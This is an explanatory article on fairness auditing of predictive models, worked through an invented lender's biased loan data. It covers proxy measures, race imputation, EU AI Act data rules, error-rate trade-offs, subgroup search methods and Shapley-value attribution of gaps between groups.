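On this scale, where 0.5 is chance, Ceccon and colleagues found values from 0.68, for ethnicity in American employment data, to 0.998, for sex in chest X-rays. A high value means that if the data contain an error, the model can confine it to one group. A high value isn't a fault in itself, since chest X-rays of men and women do look different. A low value may just mean that the second model was poor.

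The profile can help in choosing a next step. In a standard income dataset, which had strong proxies for marital status and signs of label bias, removing the strongest proxy reduced unfairness a lot. Doing the same in the employment data, where both measures were low, made hardly any difference. Ceccon and colleagues present the profile as a prototype. They give no thresholds for when a value is too high, and the measures compare only two groups at a time.

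Missing records and a real difference in default rates between groups can produce identical files. Any calculation that uses only the file must then give the same answer in both cases, however good the formula. Telling them apart takes outside data or knowledge of how the records were gathered.

### Decide which groups to compare

The law usually supplies the first list of characteristics to check. For American lenders, the list depends on the statute. A table in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) lists age and marital status under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, disability and family status under the Fair Housing Act, and race, religion, sex and national origin under both.

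Deciding how finely to divide people is harder. Broad categories can hide a group with a serious problem, but narrow ones may contain too few records to give a reliable rate. Splitting B's 800 records by sex and three age bands leaves about 133 in each group, where a true default rate of 10% could appear as 5% or 15%. A sensible compromise is to check the broad groups first, then any narrow ones that there is a specific reason to worry about, and to report the number of records beside each rate.

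The lender should also group records by branch, by year and by the bank that first made the loan. This needs no protected attribute, and it would have been enough here because every damaged record came from the smaller bank.

### When nobody recorded the group

American lenders generally may not collect an applicant's race, except for mortgages, where the law requires it. They must still avoid racial discrimination, so auditors often guess. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a surname with an address:

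P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to A and 40% to B, and 1% of the people in A and 6% of the people in B live in her postcode. The products are 0.006 for A and 0.024 for B, so the chance that she belongs to B is 0.024 out of 0.030, or 80%. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group, which is not true when relatives live near each other.

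US regulators used BISG in a case that ended with a $98 million fine for a car-loan company, and critics objected that the method exaggerates racial gaps. Chen and colleagues use an example of two neighbourhoods to explain how this can happen. The richer one has 70 applicants from group a and 30 from group b, and the lender approves all of them. The poorer one has 30 from group a and 70 from group b, and the lender refuses them all. The true approval rates are 70% for group a and 30% for group b, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns every applicant to the more common group in their neighbourhood gets rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

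The alternative is to count each person partly in both groups. Everybody in the richer neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person from a and 0.3 of a person from b, and everybody in the poorer one counts as 0.3 from a and 0.7 from b. This weighted method gives the correct gap of 40 points here, but only because the lender treats neighbours alike whatever their group. If the lender favours a's members over their neighbours from b, which is the behaviour an auditor would most like to catch, the weighted method understates the gap.

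Chen and colleagues tried both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications in which applicants had stated their race. When they guessed race from location alone, the all-or-nothing method exaggerated the gaps in approval for Black and Hispanic applicants, and the weighted one understated them. Raising the certainty required to classify someone from 50% to 90% made the exaggeration worse and increased the share of people left out from 6.5% to 63%.

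The invented lender would have the same problem. In the postcode where most applicants belong to group B, the weighted method would use the file's overall default rate of 19.2% for both groups, which would hide much of the fault the lender is looking for.

Guessing people's race can get even each group's share of the data wrong. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) used a version of BISG that also takes first names into account to guess the race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. About 74% of the people it labelled Black were Black. By the counts in the paper's table, it labelled 32% of Black voters as white and put the Black share of voters at 20.5%, when the true figure was 23.4%.

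They then gave each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of that age and sex in that postcode. Using the race voters reported themselves, the gap between Black and white voters was $2.66 a month. Xin and colleagues calculate that mixing white voters into the "Black" category would, on its own, have cut the gap to $1.71, but the gap measured with guessed race was $3.42. The errors in guessing race varied with the racial make-up and wealth of a postcode, and so do premiums. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the same method on the same data made the gap smaller.

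When people's groups are guessed, *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) advises trusting the estimated gap between groups only if the guesses are accurate and the true gap is small. If 20% of the people in each guessed group belong to the other, and the mistakes are unrelated to the outcome, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 6. The advice is hard to use as a rule of thumb, because an auditor who knew the true gap was small would have little need for the estimate.

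A more cautious approach is to report a range. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) treats the problem as one of combining separate datasets. Xin and colleagues describe its main result, which is that the combined data usually determine only a range of possible gaps. If a postcode has 100 customers, 30 of them from B, and 10 of the 100 defaulted, then anywhere from none to all 10 of the defaulters could be from B. B's default rate there is therefore between 0% and 33%. The range is wide because the data don't show which group each defaulter belongs to.

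Where the law allows, asking people which group they belong to is better than guessing. American lenders may invite applicants to state their race voluntarily, as long as the lenders use the answers only to check compliance. People who answer may differ from those who don't, so this sample should also be checked for bias. Ceccon and colleagues advise developers who have only a few group-labelled records to save them for testing the model instead of using them for training.

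### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of these checks compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include those that judge people's creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, as of 27 July 2026, training, validation and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must also have appropriate statistical properties for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and take account of the place and setting. A provider can meet these standards by combining several datasets.

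Article 10 also requires providers to address how they collected the data, where the data came from, what they assume the data measure, and which gaps prevent compliance. Providers must examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to illegal discrimination, especially when a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as the lender's refusals do. They must also take measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases.

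The article doesn't specify how representative the data must be, and it doesn't mention outcome rates. "Appropriate statistical properties" is broad enough to include them, but a provider that compared only group shares could probably argue that it had complied. The lender's file shows why that would be a poor reading of the article.

Checking for bias can require "special categories" of data that European law protects strictly, which include ethnicity, religion and health but not age or sex. Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose. The Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), replaced that paragraph with a wider permission in a new Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and the providers and users of other AI systems and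 models. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies had asked for such use to remain strictly necessary and subject to robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review, and the final text includes both conditions.

Under Article 4a, an organisation may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It must limit re-use of the data, protect them with measures such as replacing names with codes, control and document who has access, and keep them from other parties. It must also record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The article doesn't oblige the newly included organisations to look for bias.

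The permission already applies, so providers can start checking now. The duties in Article 10 come later because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready for the original date of August 2026. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. However, providers and users of any such systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

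## Compare errors across groups and search for unlisted subgroups

The invented lender can still find the fault after training its model by comparing the model's errors in groups A and B, but it needs fresh cases to do this. If it tests the model on records held back from the old file, as developers usually do, the model's average predicted default rate for B will be 25% and the records will show the same rate, so the test won't reveal the fault.

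Suppose the lender instead approves 10,000 new applicants whatever the model predicts, 8,000 from A and 2,000 from B, and waits to see who repays. As before, 10% of each group default. In A, the model would have refused 480 of the 800 defaulters and 720 of the 7,200 repayers. In B, it would have refused 160 of the 200 defaulters and 540 of the 1,800 repayers. (The earlier confusion matrix had different counts, chosen only to introduce the error rates.) A real lender is very unlikely to accept 1,000 defaults for a test, but it could approve a smaller number of applicants at random, as Monedo did.

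### What each measure answers

| Measure | Question | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the model right? | 87% | 71% |
| False positive rate | What share of repayers would it refuse? | 10% | 30% |
| False negative rate | What share of defaulters would it accept? | 40% | 20% |
| Refusal rate | What share of all applicants would it refuse? | 15% | 35% |
| Precision | What share of the people it refuses would have defaulted? | 40% | 23% |

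Overall accuracy is 83.8%, but this figure doesn't show the gap between the groups. It is also a poor guide to whether the model is worth having, because a lender that approved everyone would be right 90% of the time. Accuracy gives equal weight to rejecting a reliable borrower and approving one who defaults, whereas lenders turn away some reliable borrowers to avoid a smaller number of costly defaults.

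The false positive rate matters most to applicants who would repay, since it is their chance of being refused, which is 10% in A and 30% in B. Shareholders care more about the false negative rate, since defaults cost them money. Regulators often look at refusal rates, which they can calculate without waiting years for outcomes. Here the lender would approve 65% of B and 85% of A, a ratio of 0.76, which would fall below the 0.8 threshold in the American hiring guidelines. Precision is useful to a loan officer deciding whether to overrule the model. Of the 700 B applicants it would refuse, 540 would have repaid.

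B has the higher false positive rate but the lower false negative rate, which suggests that the model's scores for B are too high. If the model were only worse at telling repayers from defaulters in B, both error rates would usually be higher for B.

The lender can check this by testing calibration. A model is calibrated within a group if the share of members with a given score who have the outcome equals that score. For example, 15% of the people with a score of 15% should default. In the new data, the average score in B is 25%, but only 10% of B default. The old test records would not have shown this. They would still have shown the gap in false positive rates, because the missing repayers were a random selection and the model would have refused 30% of those who remained. But the manager would have had an excuse for that gap, as the next part explains.

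In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) recommend checking how well a model ranks people within each group, for example by AUC, as well as checking its calibration. They note that a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving everyone their group's default rate, which doesn't help a lender choose between applicants. They also warn that standard measures of calibration error depend on sample size, so a model can appear worse calibrated for a group merely because the group is small.

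### When the measures can't all be equal

The dispute over COMPAS was largely about which measure to use. Northpointe, the tool's developer, answered ProPublica's finding about false positives by pointing out that the tool's precision was about the same for Black and white defendants. Both were right, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains how with an equation:

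FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is another name for precision, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The equation follows from the definitions, so it holds for any yes-or-no prediction. If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

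Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related theorem about scores. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups, as defined above.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

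The theorem states that if a set of scores meets all three conditions, then either the groups have equal base rates or the inputs predict the outcome perfectly. A little algebra shows why. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let a be the average score of people with the outcome and b the average score of people without it. Then:

p = pa + (1 − p)b, so p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − a)

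The two balance conditions make a and b the same in both groups, so the odds p/(1 − p) must also be the same unless a is 1 and b is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Both results apply to human judges as well as software.

Calibrated scores can sometimes lead to decisions with equal error rates. People sometimes think the theorem rules this out, which Petersen and colleagues call a misreading. The theorem applies all three conditions to the same scores, whereas error rates describe the yes-or-no decisions that somebody makes with them. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) studies when calibrated scores can lead to equal error rates, and notes that this generally means giving up the most accurate decisions.

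This doesn't excuse the invented lender, because both of its groups have a true base rate of 10%. But a manager who trusted the old file would think B's base rate was 25%. Putting 25% into Chouldechova's equation, along with A's precision of 40% and false negative rate of 40%, gives a false positive rate of 1/3 × 1.5 × 0.6, or 30%. The lender found the same rate in B, so the manager might conclude that a real difference between the groups makes the gap unavoidable. With the true base rate, the equation gives 10%. COMPAS data count new arrests as reoffending, so label bias may also explain part of the difference between 51% and 39%.

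Where base rates really differ, the choice of which measure to put first depends on how the model is used. Chouldechova considers a simple policy of giving high-risk defendants a heavier penalty. Among defendants who don't reoffend, the average extra penalty for one group is the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the two penalties. If a high-risk label adds a year to a sentence and the gap is 20 points, the average extra penalty is about ten weeks. This is a good reason to put false positives first in sentencing. A lender that sets interest rates by score has more reason to insist on calibration, because otherwise some customers pay the wrong rate.

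### How many people a rate is based on

B's false positive rate of 30% comes from 1,800 repayers. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate r measured on n people is:

1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

If the measured error rate is 30%, the margin of error is about 2 points either way for 1,800 people. For 60 people it is about 12 points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 18% to 42%. The margin depends on the number of people who could have suffered the error, which is smaller than the group. If a subgroup has 67 applicants and 10% of them default, about 60 are repayers and only 7 are defaulters, far too few to measure a false negative rate.

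Wyant, Fronk and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Forecasting alcohol lapse risk up to two weeks in advance*, with a model that predicts when people recovering from alcohol use disorder will drink again. They trained it on short phone surveys that 151 participants answered four times a day. For predictions of drinking within the next 24 hours, the model's AUC was 0.91 overall, but it was 0.131 lower for the 20 participants who were non-White or Hispanic than for the other 131. The 95% interval for this gap is 0.057 to 0.222, so it is probably real but could be fairly modest or very large. The interval for the gap between women and men, whose numbers were almost equal, is narrower, at 0.028 to 0.059.

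Only eight of the study's participants were Black and two were Asian, so nobody can tell from these data how well the model works for either group. The study's 274,179 predictions don't make up for this, because they are hourly predictions about the same few people. Underrepresentation may well explain the racial gap, but it can't explain why the model did worse for women, who made up 49% of the participants.

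The smallest group in which a difference can be detected depends on how often the model rejects people overall. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard test for large groups and, for small groups, a Bayesian test that combines the counts with a neutral starting assumption. If a model rejects 30% of everyone, a group of 10 people needs at least 6 rejections before the difference is statistically significant. If it rejects 90% of everyone, even a group whose members were all rejected needs at least 35 people.

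*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds on this with a measure called significant excess, the part of a gap that sampling error can't explain. The lender's gap in false positive rates is 20 points. With 1,800 B repayers, its significant excess is about 18 points, and with 60 it is about 8. If the margin of error is larger than the gap, the excess is zero. In a small group, a zero may only mean that the group has too few people to show whether a real gap exists, so an auditor should report the group's size with the result.

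### Combinations that nobody listed

Comparing A with B is possible only if the lender has already thought of A and B. A model can also have equal error rates for men and women, and for young and old, while treating some combinations badly. Here is an invented set of false positive rates, with the same number of repayers in each cell:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 10% | 30% |
| 30 and over | 30% | 10% |

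The rate is 20% for men, for women, for people under 30 and for everyone older, so an auditor who checked sex and age separately would find no difference. Kearns and colleagues named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later tests found that common methods for correcting unfairness often fix gaps between the listed groups but leave substantial gaps between combinations of those groups.

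Checking every combination is difficult because there are so many. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016) calculates that four characteristics with five values each produce about a million possible subgroups, since a subgroup can include any selection of values, such as people in their twenties or forties who live in the north. Testing that many subgroups will also produce false alarms. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) points out that if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, eight tests have a 34% chance of producing at least one.

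### How Bias Scan works

Zhang and Neill's Bias Scan algorithm searches for the subgroup with the strongest evidence that outcomes differ from the model's predictions. It needs each person's predicted probability, actual outcome and characteristics to search over, which don't have to be model inputs.

For each subgroup, the algorithm compares two hypotheses. Under the null hypothesis, the predictions are correct, so a person with predicted probability pᵢ has odds of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ). Under the alternative, this is still true outside the subgroup, but inside it everyone's odds are q times what the model predicted. A search for overestimated risks considers values of q between 0 and 1. The score F(S) of a subgroup S is the logarithm of how many times more probable the alternative makes the observed outcomes, using whichever q fits best:

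F(S) = max over q of [Σ yᵢ log q − Σ log(1 − pᵢ + qpᵢ)]

The sums run over the members of the subgroup, and yᵢ is 1 for people who had the outcome and 0 for everyone else.

To keep the lender's case simple, suppose the model gives all 2,000 B applicants a risk of 25%. Only 200 of them default. The predicted odds are 1 to 3 and the actual odds are 1 to 9, so the best q is 1/3. The logarithm of 1/3 is −1.0986. The second part of the formula needs the logarithm of 1 − 0.25 + 0.25/3, or 0.8333, which is −0.1823. The score is then:

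200 × (−1.0986) − 2,000 × (−0.1823) ≈ 145

The value of q also gives the size of the sampling fault. The missing records multiplied B's odds of default by a factor D of 3, and q is 1/D. With only 100 B applicants, the score would be about 7. On the old test records, where 25% of B actually default, the best q would be 1 and the score would be zero.

The search starts from a random selection of values for each characteristic. The algorithm then takes one characteristic, such as postcode, holds the others fixed and finds the set of postcodes with the highest score. A mathematical property of the score lets the algorithm put the postcodes in order, so for 20 postcodes it tries only about 20 sets instead of more than a million. It does the same for the other characteristics until changing any one of them no longer raises the score. Because this can miss a better subgroup, the algorithm repeats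 the search from many random starting points.

Even a perfect model will have some subgroup with a positive score, so the auditor needs a threshold. Zhang and Neill find one by simulation. They generate many sets of random outcomes in which the model's predictions are correct, run the search on each and see how high the best score gets by chance. Ravishankar and colleagues derive a formula that gives a cautious threshold without simulation:

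h = 0.202M + 0.523z√M

M is the number of distinct profiles (combinations of characteristics) in the test data, and z is 1.645 for a 5% false alarm rate. With 100 profiles, the threshold is 20.2 + 8.6, or about 29. All 2,000 B applicants together score well above that, but 100 of them score far below it. The lender would need about 400 B applicants to reach the threshold.

The threshold rises with the number of profiles but doesn't depend on the number of people. Testing more people therefore makes a real fault easier to detect, while each characteristic the lender adds to the search makes it harder. With 1,000 profiles, the threshold is about 229, which even a test of 2,000 B applicants wouldn't reach.

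### Bias Scan on court and police records

Ravishankar and colleagues tested whether Bias Scan could find a bias they had introduced. Using records of 7,214 defendants in Florida, they oversampled women who had reoffended, which multiplied women's odds of reoffending in the training data by up to 10. They left the test data unchanged and repeated each experiment 100 times. When the multiplier was large enough for their theory to predict detection, Bias Scan found almost exactly the subgroup they had altered.

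They then tampered only with white women's records. They measured overlap as the number of people in both the planted and the detected subgroup, divided by the number in either. With a random forest, a flexible type of model, the overlap was about 90%. With logistic regression it levelled off at around 40%, because that model had spread the error over all women and all white people. An audit of predictions can therefore point to a broader group than the one whose records are wrong.

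Ravishankar and colleagues planted no fault in their experiment with New York police stops. They trained models to predict whether a stopped person was Black and tested them only on stops that had at least a 10% chance of turning up a weapon. They varied how many of the stops below that threshold went into the training data, from none to all in steps of 10%. Whenever they included any, Bias Scan picked out the same subgroup, people under 70 stopped outside the Bronx. Its scores were about 16% lower than the theory predicted, probably because the amount of skew varied within the subgroup.

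This is weaker evidence than the Florida experiment because nobody knew in advance which group the skew affected. Ravishankar and colleagues assumed it was the one the algorithm had found in the most skewed data. Still, the algorithm found the same group with only a tenth of the less promising stops, which suggests the result isn't a fluke.

Zhang and Neill had earlier used the method on COMPAS, after converting its scores from 1 to 10 into probabilities, and found no significant bias by race. This doesn't contradict ProPublica, because Bias Scan checks whether predictions match outcomes, while ProPublica compared error rates. The clearest errors concerned criminal history. Predictions were too low for defendants with more than five previous offences (60% predicted, 72% reoffended) and too high for those with none (38% predicted, 29% reoffended).

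After correcting for this, Zhang and Neill found that the predicted reoffending rate was too low for men under 25 (50%, when 60% reoffended) and too high for a group of 202 women charged with misdemeanours (38%, when 21% reoffended). I would be wary of the second result because the group includes only women with COMPAS scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10, and it's hard to see why a real fault would affect those scores but not the ones in between.

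Zhang and Neill also searched a dataset of consumer borrowers. A model predicted that 90% of one group of 825 people with repeated late payments would fall seriously behind, but 79% did. This group made up 470 of the 496 borrowers whom the model ranked as riskiest. After Zhang and Neill corrected the group's odds, that number fell to 286.

### Other ways to search

Bias Scan looks only for predictions that are too high or too low. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) describes DivExplorer, which can calculate any chosen error rate for every subgroup above a minimum size. In the COMPAS data, the false positive rate was 9% overall but 68% for men under 25 with more than three previous offences. This can be true even though Zhang and Neill found that the predictions for young men were too low. If most members of a group reoffend,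 a model may rate nearly all of them as high-risk, including those who don't reoffend, and still underestimate the group's average risk.

Chung and colleagues designed Slice Finder to report subgroups that are large and easy to describe. It checks single characteristics first, then combinations. It reports a subgroup only if the model's errors are larger there than elsewhere and the difference is both statistically significant and large. In a census dataset, a model that predicted people's incomes did worse for men than for women, and worse still for people with doctorates. Slice Finder doesn't search inside a subgroup it has already reported, and Pastor and colleagues object that it can therefore miss a smaller group with a more serious problem.

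A multicalibration audit checks calibration in every subgroup that a chosen family of rules can describe. Such audits usually need tens or even hundreds of thousands of samples, according to *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), which uses a newer test that needs fewer. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) found that the results are mostly noise unless the auditor adjusts for how reliable each subgroup's figures are.

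Some newer methods can provably find the worst subgroup. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, did this for Californian census records with up to 56 million possible subgroups. In a broader class of subgroups, they couldn't prove that they had found the worst one, but they still found notably larger gaps than GerryFair, the method developed by Kearns and colleagues. An audit with GerryFair could therefore pass a model that should fail.

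Their measure multiplies a subgroup's gap by its share of the population. This stops tiny groups from dominating the results, but it can also hide large gaps in those groups. The lender's model would refuse 19% of all applicants and 35% of group B. B makes up a fifth of applicants, so it scores 0.2 × 0.16, or 0.032. A group with 2% of the applicants would score only 0.016 even if the model refused all of them.

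*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares individuals instead of groups. Its tool, Remi, changes a person's protected attribute, along with anything that depends on it, and looks for the kinds of people whose decision changes. In a simulated hiring program, the decision changed for 2,250 of 30,000 applicants. The invented lender's model doesn't use the applicant's group, so changing only the group would never affect its decisions. Remi would find the fault only if the auditor knew to change the postcode too.

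Whichever method the lender uses, it should check the result on people who weren't part of the search. The worst of a million subgroups will usually look worse than it is, because it ranked worst partly by chance. When Zhang and Neill searched half of a dataset and checked the other half, the errors they had found were still there but smaller. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) includes this check in its method, which uses some hospitals to find suspicious groups of patients and different hospitals to test them. The lender could search some of its branches and test the results on the others.

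## Trace a gap between groups to the model's inputs

The invented lender knows from its test that the model's scores for B are too high, but not which inputs raise them. Feature attribution divides each applicant's score among the inputs, so the lender can compare each input's average contribution between the groups.

### Dividing one prediction

The usual method comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds. For a predictive model, the inputs are the players and the prediction is the winnings. An analyst starts from the average prediction, reveals an applicant's inputs one at a time and notes how much the prediction changes at each step. The change depends on which inputs came earlier, so the Shapley value of an input is its average change over all possible orders:

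φᵢ = (1/M!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over their M! possible orders. In each order, S is the set of inputs before input i, and v(S) is the model's average prediction given only the applicant's values for the inputs in S.

Suppose the average predicted risk is 10%. One applicant has large debts and lives in a postcode with many recorded defaults, and the model gives her a risk of 24%. The model's average prediction would be 16% given only her postcode and 12% given only her debts.

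| Order | Change from postcode | Change from debts |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode, then debts | 6 points | 8 points |
| Debts, then postcode | 12 points | 2 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 9 points | 5 points |

The two inputs reinforce each other, so each changes the prediction more when it is added second. The Shapley values add up to 14 points, the difference between her 24% and the average of 10%. They add up to this difference for any model, because in every order the changes start at the average prediction and end at the applicant's own.

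Shapley's method is the only one that adds up in this way and also meets three other conditions. A player who never changes the result gets nothing, players with identical effects get equal shares, and when two games are combined, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) points out that a model's inputs can still get different shares, because researchers define v(S) in several ways.

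An exact calculation with 20 inputs needs more than half a million combinations for each input. SHAP, the software that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, therefore uses sampling in its methods that work with any type of model.

### Dividing a gap between groups

If contributions add up for each person, they also add up for group averages. Subtracting A's averages from B's removes the starting point that both groups share, which leaves:

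average score in B − average score in A = Σ (average φᵢ in B − average φᵢ in A)

Each term on the right is one input's share of the gap. Lundberg proposed this decomposition in 2020. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) proposes a slightly different formula with the same property.

Suppose the lender's model is a logistic regression with three inputs, which adds up a score in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of default). For a linear score like this, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give a simple formula for an input's contribution:

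φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the input's weight, xᵢ is the applicant's value and μᵢ is the average value in a set of reference records. Because μᵢ is the same for every applicant, it cancels when the lender compares two groups. An input's contribution to the gap is its weight times the difference between the two groups' average values for that input.

| Input | Weight | Average in B | Average in A | Share of the gap |
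|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in one of B's main postcodes (1 or 0) | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Years with the bank | −0.05 | 4 | 9 | 0.25 |
| Income, in thousands | −0.01 | 30 | 35 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | | 1.10 |

Adding 1.10 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 3, which is D, the factor by which the missing records raised B's odds of default. The postcode accounts for nearly three quarters of the gap. On its own it multiplies the odds by 2.2, compared with 1.3 for years with the bank and 1.05 for income.

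The lender should therefore start with the records from those postcodes, and it might notice that most of B's records came from the smaller bank. The other two inputs still can't be ruled out as sources of bias, though. Customers who came from the smaller bank haven't been with the lender for long. A short history might predict default, or it might just be another sign that someone belongs to B, and its share would be 0.25 in both cases.

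This calculation covers the scores of all applicants. To investigate the false positive rate, the lender could average the contributions over repayers only.

### Seven simulated scenarios

*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a page in SHAP's documentation, applies the method to 10,000 simulated borrowers, about half of them women, whose records contain known faults. Four hidden qualities, such as how stable a person's income is, determine who defaults. They also shape the four inputs the model can use, which are job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. Sex has no effect on any of this, so men and women truly default at about the same rate, roughly 40%. Any sizeable gap between their average scores must therefore come from an error.

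| Scenario | Fault | Women's average predicted risk, compared with men's | Inputs responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Same | None |
| B | Women's reported income is too low, by up to 30,000 | Higher | Reported income |
| C | Some of women's late payments are missing | Lower | Late payments |
| D | Women's recorded default rate is 30% instead of 40% | Same | None |
| E | As D, with an extra input related to sex | Lower | The extra input |
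| F | As E, and women's job histories are too short | Same | The extra input and job history, in opposite directions |
| G | As F, with sex as an input | Lower | Sex and job history, in opposite directions |

Scenarios B and C are the easy cases because one input is wrong for women, and the split identifies that input whether the error hurts or helps them.

The main objection to the method is that, according to the documentation, the split can't distinguish misreported income from a real difference in income. If women in scenario B really earned less, the model would again give them a higher average risk, and reported income would again be responsible. The simulation's code has a setting that lowers women's true income, but none of the seven scenarios uses it. A lender can correct a false income figure but not a real difference, so someone would have to check the reported incomes against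 payslips or tax records. The same limit applies to the lender's 0.80, because the split would show that the gap comes through the postcode input even if people there really did default more often.

In scenario D, the labels are wrong for women, but the predictions show no gap between women and men. None of the four inputs is a proxy for sex, so the model spreads the error evenly, and its average prediction should be about 35% for both groups. An auditor who checked only for a gap would pass this model, although it underestimates everyone's risk.

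Scenario E adds a proxy, a "brand X purchase score" that tends to be higher for women. The model uses the score to predict lower risks for women, and the split attributes the gap to the score, even though the simulation records it correctly. This is the closest of the seven scenarios to the lender's situation, since the lender's postcodes are also correct. An analyst who took the lender's split literally might spend weeks checking the addresses for errors.

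In scenario F, the unrecorded defaults make women look safer and the shortened job histories make them look riskier. The two errors roughly cancel, so the total shows no measurable gap, but splitting it by input reveals both errors. They don't cancel for a woman who never shops at brand X, who gets no benefit from the first error but still looks riskier because of the second.

Scenario G adds sex to the model's inputs to diagnose the cause of the gap. The purchase score's whole share of the gap then moves to sex, while job history's share does not change. According to the documentation, the part that moved came from wrong labels and the part that stayed came from a wrong input. The overall gap grows, so nobody should use this version of the model to make decisions.

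The conclusion is right for the simulation, where nothing else would make women's recorded outcomes differ from those of men with the same inputs. In real data, a gap caused by missing records or by a real difference in default rates would also move to the new input. If the lender added group membership as an input, much of the postcode's 0.80 would probably move to it in either case. The trick can distinguish a wrongly measured input from a problem with outcomes, but it can't show what that problem is.

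The simulation also makes the gap easier to trace because each of the model's 500 decision trees makes a single split, so every input has a separate effect on the score. In most flexible models, inputs interact, so how the gap is divided among them depends on choices that the simulation hardly tests.

### When a model stops using the protected attribute

Begley and colleagues tried the method on American census records, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Their first model used sex as an input, and its average prediction differed between men and women by 0.193. They then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The contribution of sex fell to zero, but the gap shrank only to 0.184, and the two models' predictions agreed for more than 98% of people. The contributions of marital status and relationship (a person's role in the household) had risen to replace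 that of sex.

A company that reported only the contribution of sex could have presented the second model as fair. Reporting every input's contribution prevents this, because the contributions must add up to the gap even if a developer pushes any one of them to zero.

### Splitting a gap in error rates

*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) connects Shapley values to the three main families of fairness criteria. Independence requires the same rate of positive predictions, such as refusals, in each group. Separation requires the same true and false positive rates in each group. Sufficiency requires both positive and negative predictions to be equally reliable across groups.

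They apply Shapley's method twice. In the first stage, the players are the groups. With v standing for a rate such as the true positive rate, divided by what random guessing would achieve, the shares of two groups are:

φ₁ = ½ [v(everyone) + v(group 1) − v(group 2)]

φ₂ = ½ [v(everyone) + v(group 2) − v(group 1)]

Subtracting group 2's share from group 1's gives v(group 1) − v(group 2), so the shares are equal exactly when the groups' rates are equal. This mostly restates the criterion. The benefit comes from the second stage, which divides each group's share among the inputs and tests whether the differences could be due to chance.

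Amri-Jouidel and colleagues used four inputs from the same census records as Begley and colleagues. Their model was better at identifying high earners among men than among women, by 0.482 on their scale. This is a gap of 24 percentage points in the true positive rate, because random guessing has a true positive rate of 50% here.

| Input | Share of the gap | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.430 | 21.5 |
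| Hours worked per week | 0.281 | 14.1 |
| Years of education | 0.067 | 3.4 |
| Marital status | −0.296 | −14.8 |
| Total | 0.482 | 24.1 |

The share for education could easily be due to chance, but the other three are statistically significant. The negative share means marital status narrows the gap, since it helps the model find high-earning women more than high-earning men.

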